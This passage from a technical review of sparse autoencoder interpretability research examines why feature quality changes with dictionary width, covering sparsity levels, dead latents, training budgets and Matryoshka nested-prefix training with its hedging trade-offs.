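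Some SAEBench results fit the claim that typical L0 values are too low. Among the benchmark's SAEs with 65k latents, ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the best single-latent probing scores. TPP and RAVEL scores were highest at an L0 above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that very sparse SAEs have to combine several concepts in each active latent. They still recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, since interpretability is better at low L0. If most of these SAEs are too sparse, the decline in SCR and TPP with width might be smaller at a higher L0.

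### Dense latents at high L0

An L0 close to the number of dimensions causes a different problem. An SAE can then reconstruct activations by learning the $k$ directions along which they vary most, much as principal component analysis does, and keeping the latents for those directions active nearly all the time. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so 512 such directions would capture most of the variance. Gao and colleagues suspected that this was why their trends did not hold at $k = 512$.

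To check for dense solutions, they took the 768 latents that fired most often in each SAE, averaged their firing rates and divided by $k$. The result would be $1/768$ if an SAE used only these latents, and $1/n$ if all $n$ latents fired equally often. For an SAE with 32,768 latents, the second value is 43 times smaller. Dense solutions began to appear at a $k$ of about 256 and were much more common at 512. At 512, the reconstruction error was also much less sensitive to width. This makes sense if a few hundred dense latents account for most of the reconstruction, because additional rare latents can then improve it only slightly.

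A few dense latents appear even in sparse SAEs. Gao and colleagues always found the same two densest latents across GPT-2 SAEs of different widths. One fires more strongly later in the text and is active on about 40% of tokens, and the other fires more strongly earlier and is active on about 35%. The third densest responds to the first token and is active on about 30%, and another responds to repetitive text and is active on about 20%. Widening the SAE did not eliminate these latents by splitting them. Together they account for about 1.25 active latents per token on average, a small share even at a $k$ of 32.

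The same L0 can therefore be safe in one language model and too high in another. Pythia-160M also has 768 dimensions, so SAEBench's highest L0 target, 640, is 83% of Pythia's dimension count but 28% of Gemma-2-2B's. If the threshold for dense solutions is about a third of the dimensions in every model, SAEBench's two highest targets (320 and 640) are above it in Pythia but below it in Gemma.

### Training budget

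SAEBench trains its SAEs on 500 million tokens, which at an L0 of 80 gives 40 billion latent activations at every width. The average latent fires about 9.8 million times in an SAE with 4,096 latents and about 610,000 times in one with 65,536. The reconstruction loss adjusts a latent's weights only on tokens where that latent is active, so the average latent in the wider SAE has fewer tokens to learn from.

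The median latent gets less training than the average one. In Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, the logarithm of the firing rate was roughly normally distributed, so a few very common latents raise the average. If one standard deviation were a fivefold difference in firing rate, the median latent in the 65k SAE would fire about 167,000 times.

To see whether 500 million tokens are enough for training, Karvonen and colleagues tested 16k TopK and ReLU SAEs after 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 million tokens. Many measures had reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens and improved slowly after that. They warn that larger dictionaries may need more training. In the first release of their benchmark, they found that different measures levelled off at very different points. The interpretability score, for example, kept rising throughout training.

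Two rough calculations suggest that the 65k SAEs had also passed the stage that the 16k SAEs reached at 50 million tokens. The 16k SAEs had received about 3,050 tokens per latent by then, and the 65k SAEs finished training with 7,600. If the tokens needed for convergence instead grow as $n^{0.6}$, as in the OpenAI grid, the 65k SAEs, at four times the width, would need about 2.3 times as many tokens, or 115 million.

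But an SAE can reach most of its final score before it converges. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained their baseline ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small for about 51 billion tokens, roughly 100 times SAEBench's budget. They did not have enough compute to train their 16-million-latent GPT-4 SAE to convergence, and trained it on 40 billion tokens.

Whether undertraining exaggerates a width trend depends on the measure:

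- Interpretability scores rise with both training and width. Undertraining lowers the scores of wide SAEs, so the true gain from width is probably larger than the measured one.
- Absorption increases with both training and width. Undertrained wide SAEs should have less absorption than fully trained ones, so the measured increase is probably too small.
- SCR scores generally improve with training but get worse with width in most designs. Undertraining could account for part of this decline.

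The learning rate may add to the problem. Gao and colleagues found that the largest rate at which training converges falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so it should be a quarter as large at 65k latents as at 4k. SAEBench starts every width at the same rate, 0.0003, and lowers it over the last fifth of training. One rate is unlikely to suit both widths, though the reduction at the end may help the wider SAEs.

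Training on a fixed number of tokens also gives the wider SAE far more compute, because the compute per token grows in proportion to the number of latents. With the compute of a 4k SAE, a 65k SAE could process only 31 million tokens, fewer than the 50 million at which many scores had nearly levelled off. A researcher with a fixed amount of compute may therefore see smaller gains from width than SAEBench reports.

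### Dead latents

SAEBench's results for ReLU SAEs show how much dead latents can distort a comparison. In the first release, these SAEs had low absorption, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to a high share of dead latents. For the second release, they replaced the training method, which was based on early Anthropic work, with Anthropic's updated method from April 2024, and absorption became the highest of any design.

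This explanation is plausible because a 65k SAE with three quarters of its latents dead would have only about 16,000 live ones, and its absorption score might resemble that of a 16k SAE. Comparing SAEs by nominal width would then hide most of the trend. But Karvonen and colleagues changed the whole training method, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of dead latents.

Dead latents make reconstruction worse because the SAE has fewer latents to choose from, but they do not directly lower SAEBench's interpretability score, which samples only live latents. A wide SAE with many dead latents can therefore still score well on interpretability and absorption.

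Longer training can revive some dead latents. In a GPT-2 SAE with 2 million latents, Gao and colleagues found that the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally fell when they used their countermeasures. A short run may therefore stop while many latents are still dead, and this is more likely in a wide SAE.

### Cases where wider SAEs reconstruct worse

Better reconstruction is usually the most reliable gain from width, but two studies from 2026 found exceptions. In *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan (2026) trained SAEs on six neural networks for electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. All six networks have 768-dimensional activations. Duan trained 450 SAEs on each of two collections of recordings, PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG, covering five depths, five widths and three random seeds. All the SAEs use BatchTopK with $k = 96$. The table shows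 averages over the networks, depths and seeds. $R^2$ is one minus the normalised reconstruction error, so 1 is perfect.

| Width | PTB-XL: $R^2$ | PTB-XL: dead share | PTB-XL: live latents | MIMIC: $R^2$ | MIMIC: dead share | MIMIC: live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.968 | 1.9% | 750 | 0.973 | 3.2% | 740 |
| 3,072 | 0.953 | 4.2% | 2,940 | 0.971 | 13.4% | 2,660 |
| 6,144 | 0.949 | 12.7% | 5,360 | 0.971 | 27.7% | 4,440 |
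| 12,288 | 0.947 | 33.8% | 8,130 | 0.971 | 46.1% | 6,620 |
| 24,576 | 0.948 | 60.4% | 9,730 | 0.970 | 63.6% | 8,950 |

On PTB-XL, the normalised error rose from 0.032 at the narrowest width to 0.052 at the widest. The dictionary grew 32-fold, but the number of live latents grew only about 13-fold, and the last doubling of the dictionary added just 20% more.

A wider SAE can always contain the narrower one, so the worse reconstruction must come from how the SAEs were trained or from a difference between the training and test data. Duan trained each SAE on 8,000 batches of 256 activation vectors, or about 2 million vectors, compared with 500 million in SAEBench. PTB-XL has only 15,149 training recordings, fewer than the widest SAE has latents. If each recording supplies one vector, the SAE trained on each vector about 135 times, and some latents may have specialised in single recordings. The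 results on MIMIC, which has 70,260 training recordings, support this explanation. Reconstruction there hardly changed with width even though a larger share of latents was dead, so dead latents alone do not explain the decline on PTB-XL.

The shares of dead latents may be too high because Duan measured them on small held-out sets, where latents that fire rarely can be counted as dead. PTB-XL's validation set has 3,325 recordings, and a latent that fires on one recording in 10,000 would have a 72% chance of not firing on any of them.

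On MIMIC, narrow SAEs also had latents that matched medical measurements slightly better. Duan picked the latent that correlated best with each of seven measurements, such as heart rate. The average correlation fell from 0.299 at the narrowest width to 0.283 at the widest, and the share of measurements with a correlation of at least 0.20 fell from 71% to 63%. This could be because latents fire less often in wider SAEs. If a measurement is normally distributed and a latent fires with constant strength on exactly the highest values, their correlation is 0.62 when the latent fires on an eighth of recordings, as the average latent does at width 768. The correlation is 0.19 when the latent fires on about 0.4% of recordings, the average at width 24,576. The measured decline is much smaller, probably because wide SAEs keep some latents that fire often.

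In a separate test at the middle depth, Duan increased $k$ in proportion to width, from 12 for 768 latents to 384 for 24,576, which keeps the average firing rate at 1.6%. Averaged over widths, $R^2$ was 0.012 to 0.042 lower than with a constant $k$, and the average correlation with medical measurements was 0.004 to 0.014 lower. The rule for choosing $k$ can therefore change reconstruction scores by as much as width does, but these averages do not show whether the decline with width disappears when the firing rate is constant.

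The second exception comes from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs with 16k and 65k latents on every layer of the model, using L0 targets of 80 and 160. They measured how much the model's loss increased when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activation. For the outputs of attention sub-layers, which combine information from different tokens, the 65k SAEs were less consistent across layers than the 16k SAEs. At layer 2, the 65k attention SAEs also explained relatively little of the variance at both L0 targets.

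He and colleagues suggest that the wider SAEs split attention features into less consistent pieces and have more feature absorption. This may be true, but it doesn't easily explain the worse reconstruction, since an SAE can split or absorb features and still reconstruct activations perfectly. Training problems seem at least as likely a cause. The team used the same learning rate for both widths, and they suggest that the larger dictionary may have been harder to train on layer 2.

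### Differences between language models

Karvonen and colleagues found similar reconstruction trends in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, but the measures that rely on labelled concepts (absorption, sparse probing, SCR and TPP) showed substantially different patterns in the two models. They think these measures depend on the model representing spelling, professions and demographic traits well, which a small model may not do. They therefore base their main conclusions on Gemma.

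A weakly represented concept can also make a score noisier. A one-point error in measured accuracy changes the SCR score by about 0.03 if the gap between the biased classifier and the reference classifier is 35 points, but by 0.10 if the gap is 10 points. An error of 0.10 could hide a modest effect of width, so the difference between the two models does not necessarily mean that width affects their features differently.

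Width trends are more consistent across models in tests that don't use labelled concepts. For example, Tian and colleagues' sensitivity scores fell with width in both models. Absorption and concept removal also followed the same trends in the 2B and 9B Gemma models.

The same SAE width can also be large for one model and small for another. An SAE with 65,536 latents has about 85 latents per dimension in Pythia-160M and 28 in Gemma-2-2B. Larger models may also represent more features. With $k = 32$, Gao and colleagues needed more latents to reach the same normalised error in larger models from the GPT-4 family, and the error fell more slowly with width. A width that causes a lot of feature splitting in a small model may therefore be too small for a large one.

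Where in the model the SAE is trained also matters. In Qwen3, SAEs on attention outputs damaged the model's predictions more than SAEs on the residual stream did. Lieberum and colleagues found the opposite in Gemma 2. The cause is unclear because the studies used different models, training data and widths. Still, a width trend found in one part of one model may not apply elsewhere.

### A design that would isolate width

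An experiment to isolate the effect of width would control four things:

1. Sparsity: train every width at several L0 values and compare the full curves. The results should include a comparison at equal L0, one at each width's best L0, and one at equal firing rates where possible. For penalty-based designs that miss their targets, the researcher can keep only the $k$ largest latents on each token after training. Gao and colleagues found that this sometimes works better than training a ReLU SAE with a stronger penalty.
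2. Live latents: use countermeasures against dead latents, count the live ones on the same large sample of text, and plot scores against that number instead of the nominal width.
3. Training: tune the learning rate at each width and train until each measure stops changing, since interpretability may still be improving after reconstruction has levelled off.
4. Random seeds: train several SAEs for every combination of width and L0, so that differences between widths can be compared with differences between training runs.

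The third requirement takes the most compute. If the tokens needed for convergence grow as $n^{0.6}$ and the compute per token grows as $n$, total compute grows as $n^{1.6}$, so training a 65k SAE to convergence would take about 84 times as much compute as training a 4k SAE. The OpenAI grid met this requirement, but only for a small model and without tests of absorption or concept removal.

Comparing widths requires several seeds because retraining can change scores as much as width does. Duan's two tests both included independently trained SAEs with 6,144 latents and $k = 96$, and their scores differed by up to 0.027. Average $R^2$ on PTB-XL varied by only 0.021 across all widths.

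## Matryoshka training: nested dictionaries that change the width trend

Careful comparisons can show how much quality falls as an SAE gets wider, but not why. If splitting and absorption cause the fall, an SAE whose training loss discourages them should lose less quality at large widths. Testing this requires changing the loss, because Chanin and colleagues concluded from their first-letter experiments that tuning an SAE's size or sparsity is not enough to remove absorption.

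The best-known attempt is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs whose smaller parts must each work as an SAE on their own.

### Nested prefixes and the summed loss

An ordinary SAE makes one reconstruction from its whole dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in a fixed order and makes several reconstructions, each from a longer prefix of that order. For 65,536 latents, Bussmann and colleagues used prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Each training step works as follows:

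1. The encoder computes all the latents once, and the BatchTopK rule keeps the largest values, as in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.
2. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the first 2,048 latents and the constant bias.
3. It adds the contribution of the next 4,096 latents to get another reconstruction, and continues until it has five.
4. The loss adds up the squared errors of all five.

In symbols, with $\mathcal{M}$ as the set of prefix lengths, the loss is

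$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - \big(W_{\text{dec}}^{(m)} f^{(m)}(x) + b_{\text{dec}}\big) \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where $f^{(m)}(x)$ contains only the first $m$ latents, $W_{\text{dec}}^{(m)}$ contains their decoder directions, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the extra term against dead latents, with weight $\alpha$. An ordinary BatchTopK SAE is the special case with a single prefix.

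Latent 100 contributes to all five reconstructions, while latent 60,000 contributes only to the last. The early latents have to reconstruct the input as well as possible without the later ones, so training favours common, general concepts for them. The later latents can only reduce the remaining error, which favours specific concepts. Using five reconstructions made training take about 50% longer.

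### What absorption now costs

The absorption example shows how the new loss works. The general feature A is present in 25% of inputs, and the specific feature B is present in 5%, always together with A. Suppose the small prefix contains only the general latent, and the specific latent comes after it.

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error of the small prefix | 0.05 | 0.10 |
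| Average squared error of the full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Average number of active latents | 0.30 | 0.25 |

When both features are present and each has its own latent, the small prefix reconstructs A and misses B, so its squared error is 1. Under absorption, the general latent for A does not fire, so the small prefix reconstructs nothing and its error is 2. An ordinary SAE has no small prefix, so the two solutions differ only in sparsity, which favors absorption.

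The loss also favours putting the latent for A first. If the latent for B came first, the small prefix would miss A on every input that contains it, and its average error would be 0.25.

Chanin and colleagues' path from no absorption ($\delta = 0$) to full absorption ($\delta = 1$) shows where the two pressures balance. At position $\delta$, the general latent fires at $1-\delta$ when both features are present, so the small prefix misses all of B and a part $\delta$ of A. Its squared error on those inputs is $1 + \delta^2$. If an L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$ applies to each prefix, the part of the loss that depends on $\delta$ is

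$$p_{AB}\,(\delta^2 - 2\lambda\delta),$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the probability of both features. This is lowest at $\delta = \lambda$. In an ordinary SAE the corresponding term is $-p_{AB}\lambda\delta$, which is lowest at full absorption. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the general latent would therefore fire at 0.9 instead of falling silent. The calculation keeps everything else about the SAE fixed, but it suggests that nesting should leave a little partial absorption.

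Matryoshka training protects against absorption only between latents in different groups. If the latent for words starting with S is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" is in the last group, failing to fire the S latent on "short" increases four of the five error terms. If both latents are in the same group, every prefix contains both or neither, so absorption adds no extra error. The last group holds 53% of a 65k dictionary, so many pairs of latents are unprotected.

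### Results in small models and in Gemma

Bussmann and colleagues first used artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, so that a feature could occur only with its parent. In an ordinary SAE with 20 latents, parent latents stopped firing when one of their children was present. In a Matryoshka SAE of the same size, they kept firing, and the decoder directions matched the true features with only small overlaps.

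In a small language model trained on children's stories, the same problem arose naturally as the SAE got wider. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent skipped "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity had the specific latents as well as a general one that fired on those names too.

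The larger test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At 65k latents and an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The large fall in absorption came with a two-point drop in explained variance. The loss recovered was about the same at higher L0, so the extra error may lie mostly in parts of the activation that have little effect on Gemma's predictions.

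Composite latents were also less common in Matryoshka SAEs. The researchers trained meta-SAEs, which break decoder directions into shared parts, on SAEs with 2,304 to 36,864 latents. At the widest size, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka directions. This share rose with width for BatchTopK SAEs and stayed roughly constant for Matryoshka SAEs, so the gap grew.

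To compare widths, the team averaged benchmark results over L0 values of 40, 80 and 160 for SAEs with 4k, 16k and 65k latents. On almost all the measures, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady as they got wider, while other designs often got worse. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar pattern in SAEBench, where SCR scores rose with width for Matryoshka SAEs and absorption stayed nearly stable.

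At 65k latents, they found Matryoshka SAEs best on five of their eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. In their web summary, however, they described the probing result as only "near best". They reported that hierarchical designs typically led by 30% to 40% on SCR and absorption. For reconstruction at an L0 below 100, Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of seven, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs often had no advantage on the other measures either.

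SAEBench is not an independent replication. Two of the four people who wrote the Matryoshka paper, Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda, also worked on SAEBench, and both studies used the same layer of the same model, the same number of training tokens and the same tests. Their agreement shows that the results are consistent within one setup, which is weaker evidence than a replication by another group on another model.

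### Where the advantage disappears

The advantage is largest at 65k latents, and Karvonen and colleagues say it may be "diminished or non-existent at smaller scales". We would expect this if nesting works by preventing absorption, since a narrow SAE has few specific latents that could absorb anything.

Matryoshka SAEs showed no advantage on SCR in the smaller Pythia-160M. This result is harder to explain, because a 65k dictionary is larger relative to Pythia than to Gemma and might be expected to show more splitting and absorption. Pythia may represent the tested concepts too weakly to show a difference. Bussmann and colleagues also tried small models trained only on chess and Othello moves, where the true board features are known, and found no significant difference between designs. At a high L0, Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse.

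Matryoshka SAEs may also improve with width because their prefixes grow. Bussmann and colleagues describe their standard groups as fixed fractions of the dictionary, starting with 1/32. If they used these fractions at every width, the smallest prefix had 128 latents in the 4k SAE, 512 in the 16k SAE and 2,048 in the 65k SAE. An SAE with 128 latents has to mix many concepts, so the narrow Matryoshka SAEs may have scored poorly because their first prefix was too small. Part of the improvement would then come from less hedging in that prefix, in addition to any reduction in absorption. Keeping the first prefix at 2,048 latents while the rest of the dictionary grows would separate the two effects.

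### Varying the strength of the nesting

If the nested loss causes the better scores, weakening it should bring the scores closer to those of an ordinary SAE. Bussmann and colleagues trained several variants on 200 million tokens to check their design. They focused on 65k latents because the differences were smaller at 16k.

- They gave each prefix a loss weight in proportion to the latents it adds. For prefixes with 25%, 50% and 100% of the dictionary, the weights were 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 instead of a third each. The effect on Gemma's predictions was then about the same as for a BatchTopK SAE, but absorption and SCR were worse than with equal weights.
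- They used three prefixes instead of five. Loss recovered improved, while absorption and SCR got worse.
- They used ten prefixes. Absorption improved slightly, and loss recovered and interpretability got much worse.
- They stopped the errors of larger prefixes from adjusting the latents in smaller ones. Absorption improved at low L0, but loss recovered, sparse probing and SCR all got worse.

Less pressure on the small prefixes consistently gives better reconstruction and more absorption, whether it comes from changing the loss weights or the number of prefixes. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between two unrelated designs, because the variants differ in little else. The results with blocked adjustments are harder to reconcile with the simple account, since absorption fell but concept removal got worse.

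### The objection: small prefixes hedge

Matryoshka training relies on the assumption that a narrow SAE represents general features correctly, so that later latents have no gaps to fill. David Chanin, who worked on the benchmark with Karvonen and colleagues, disputed this assumption in a comment on the Alignment Forum. He argued that when a specific feature occurs together with a general one, the narrow SAE mixes them, and the Matryoshka SAE inherits the mixture in its early latents.

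An earlier attempt to prevent absorption had a similar problem. A tied SAE uses the same direction for each latent's encoder and decoder, which rules out the mismatch between them that absorption needs. According to *Broken Latents*, a blog post on artificial examples, tied SAEs seemed to solve absorption when they had enough latents, but failed when they had fewer latents than there were true features. Tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B still seemed to show absorption or something like it.

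The example with A and B shows how the hedging survives nesting. Suppose the general latent fires with strength 1 whenever A is present, and its direction is $A + cB$. The small prefix has the lowest error at $c = 0.2$, as in the one-latent SAE. The full dictionary prefers $c = 0$, because the specific latent can supply B when it is needed but cannot remove it when A occurs alone. If the small prefix has weight $w$ in the loss and the full dictionary has weight 1, the best compromise is

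$$c = \frac{w}{5w + 4}.$$

With equal weights, $c$ is 0.11, which is about half as much mixing as in a one-latent SAE. It falls to 0.05 at $w = 0.25$ and reaches zero only at $w = 0$, where the SAE is an ordinary one.

Chanin and colleagues describe this in their work on hedging as a trade of one fault for another. Absorption gives the encoder of the general latent a negative component of the specific feature, so that it stays silent. Hedging gives it a positive one. They therefore proposed adjusting the weight of each prefix until the two cancel:

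$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m\big(\lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda S_m\big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty, and $\beta_m$ is the weight of that prefix. Setting every $\beta_m$ to 1 gives the standard Matryoshka SAE, and setting all but the last to 0 gives an ordinary SAE.

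They tested this on artificial data with one general feature, present in 25% of inputs, and three specific ones, each present in 15% of the inputs with the general feature. The small prefix had one latent. With no weight on that prefix, the SAE showed absorption. When only the small prefix could adjust its own latent, which is like giving the prefix infinite weight, the latent mixed in all three specific features. At a weight of 0.25, the SAE learned the features almost perfectly.

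But one weight cannot suit every pair of features. When the researchers changed the frequencies of the specific features to 2%, 20% and 50%, the best weight was about 0.17. Even at that weight, the general latent still mixed in some of the most common specific feature and had a slight gap for the rarest one. A separate weight for each latent might work better, but the researchers did not test this. They also started training from the correct solution, so the experiment tests whether the loss keeps an SAE at that solution, not whether training would find it.

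### Rebalancing in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues then trained rebalanced SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with nested prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and all 32,768 latents. Each SAE had an L0 of 40 and was trained on 500 million tokens. They set each prefix's weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger prefix's weight. With a multiplier of 0.75, the weights from smallest to largest prefix are 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. They trained ten SAEs with different random seeds for each multiplier, more than most comparisons in this field include.

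A multiplier of about 0.75 gave better results than either a standard Matryoshka SAE or an ordinary SAE on TPP, sparse probing and the number of latents per first letter. Absorption stayed low. The SCR score, however, was better at higher multipliers. The researchers expected SCR and TPP to measure the same thing and say they do not fully understand why the two scores differ here.

These results support the claim that equal weights are not ideal, but they may exaggerate how much hedging hurts in practice. The smallest prefix had 128 latents, compared with 2,048 in Bussmann and colleagues' main SAE, and hedging is far stronger at 128. Lowering the early weights should therefore help less in their SAE.

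The measurements on real SAEs partly answer Chanin's objection. Matryoshka SAEs led on SCR and TPP at 65k latents despite hedging, and in his own team's experiment SCR was better with more weight on the small prefixes. But Bussmann and colleagues' variant with blocked adjustments gives the objection some support. It corresponds to the artificial case in which the small prefix adjusts its own latents alone, and it had less absorption but worse probing and concept removal, as hedging predicts.

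Every SAE in the rebalancing experiment had the same width, so the experiment does not show how the width trend changes. If hedging in the early prefixes is an important problem, the best multiplier should rise as those prefixes grow, because wider prefixes hedge less.

### Whether nesting identifies the cause

The Matryoshka results show that quality does not have to fall with width as it does for ordinary SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues trained and tested all designs in the same way, so if a different loss reverses the decline, a small training budget or a fixed number of zeroed latents cannot fully explain it.

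However, general concepts may be easier to remove from a Matryoshka SAE partly because nesting trains their latents more, which could have made up for some undertraining. In a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents, about 22 of the 32 latents active on an average token were among the first 2,304. The average latent in that group fired on about 1% of tokens, compared with 0.02% for the last 18,432. Early latents also receive gradients from every term of the loss.

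It is also uncertain which fault matters most. Karvonen and colleagues hypothesize that Matryoshka SAEs improve because the hierarchy prevents splitting. But nesting reduces splitting, absorption and composite latents together, so a better score does not show which reduction caused it. Absorption alone is unlikely to explain the SCR results, because blocking adjustments to the smaller prefixes reduced absorption but made SCR worse. Absorption also doesn't easily explain the results for ReLU SAEs, which had the most absorption of any design, yet their SCR scores also improved with width according to one of SAEBench's conflicting accounts.

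*Sparse but Wrong* describes how features mix at low L0, a competing cause that nesting does not remove. The Matryoshka advantage is clearest at an L0 between 40 and 200 and often disappears above that. A higher L0 reduces both absorption and this mixing, so either could explain the pattern.

Some problems remain in wide Matryoshka SAEs. Tian and colleagues found that Matryoshka latents also missed similar texts more often as width grew from 4k to 65k, and Grandien and colleagues still found general latents that fired too weakly in image models. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that an SAE will learn the same useful features in another training run or at another sparsity. Changing the encoder rather than the loss can also alter the width trend, since Vafaii and colleagues' step-by-step encoder kept improving with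 width.

Benchmark scores are also an imperfect guide to whether an SAE has found the model's own features. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several tests. So a higher score for a Matryoshka SAE is better evidence that nesting changes the property being tested than that the model organises its concepts in the same hierarchy.

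The evidence fits the claim that splitting and absorption cause much of the decline, and the graded results from weaker and stronger nesting make a coincidence unlikely. The evidence does not establish how much each contributes. An experiment could show more by following individual concepts instead of averaging over whole SAEs. For each concept, researchers would measure how many latents share it and how large its gaps are at each width, then check whether the concepts with the largest increases also become the hardest to remove. If nesting helped those concepts most and left the others unchanged, that would link the improvement to the splitting and absorption that nesting was meant to fix.
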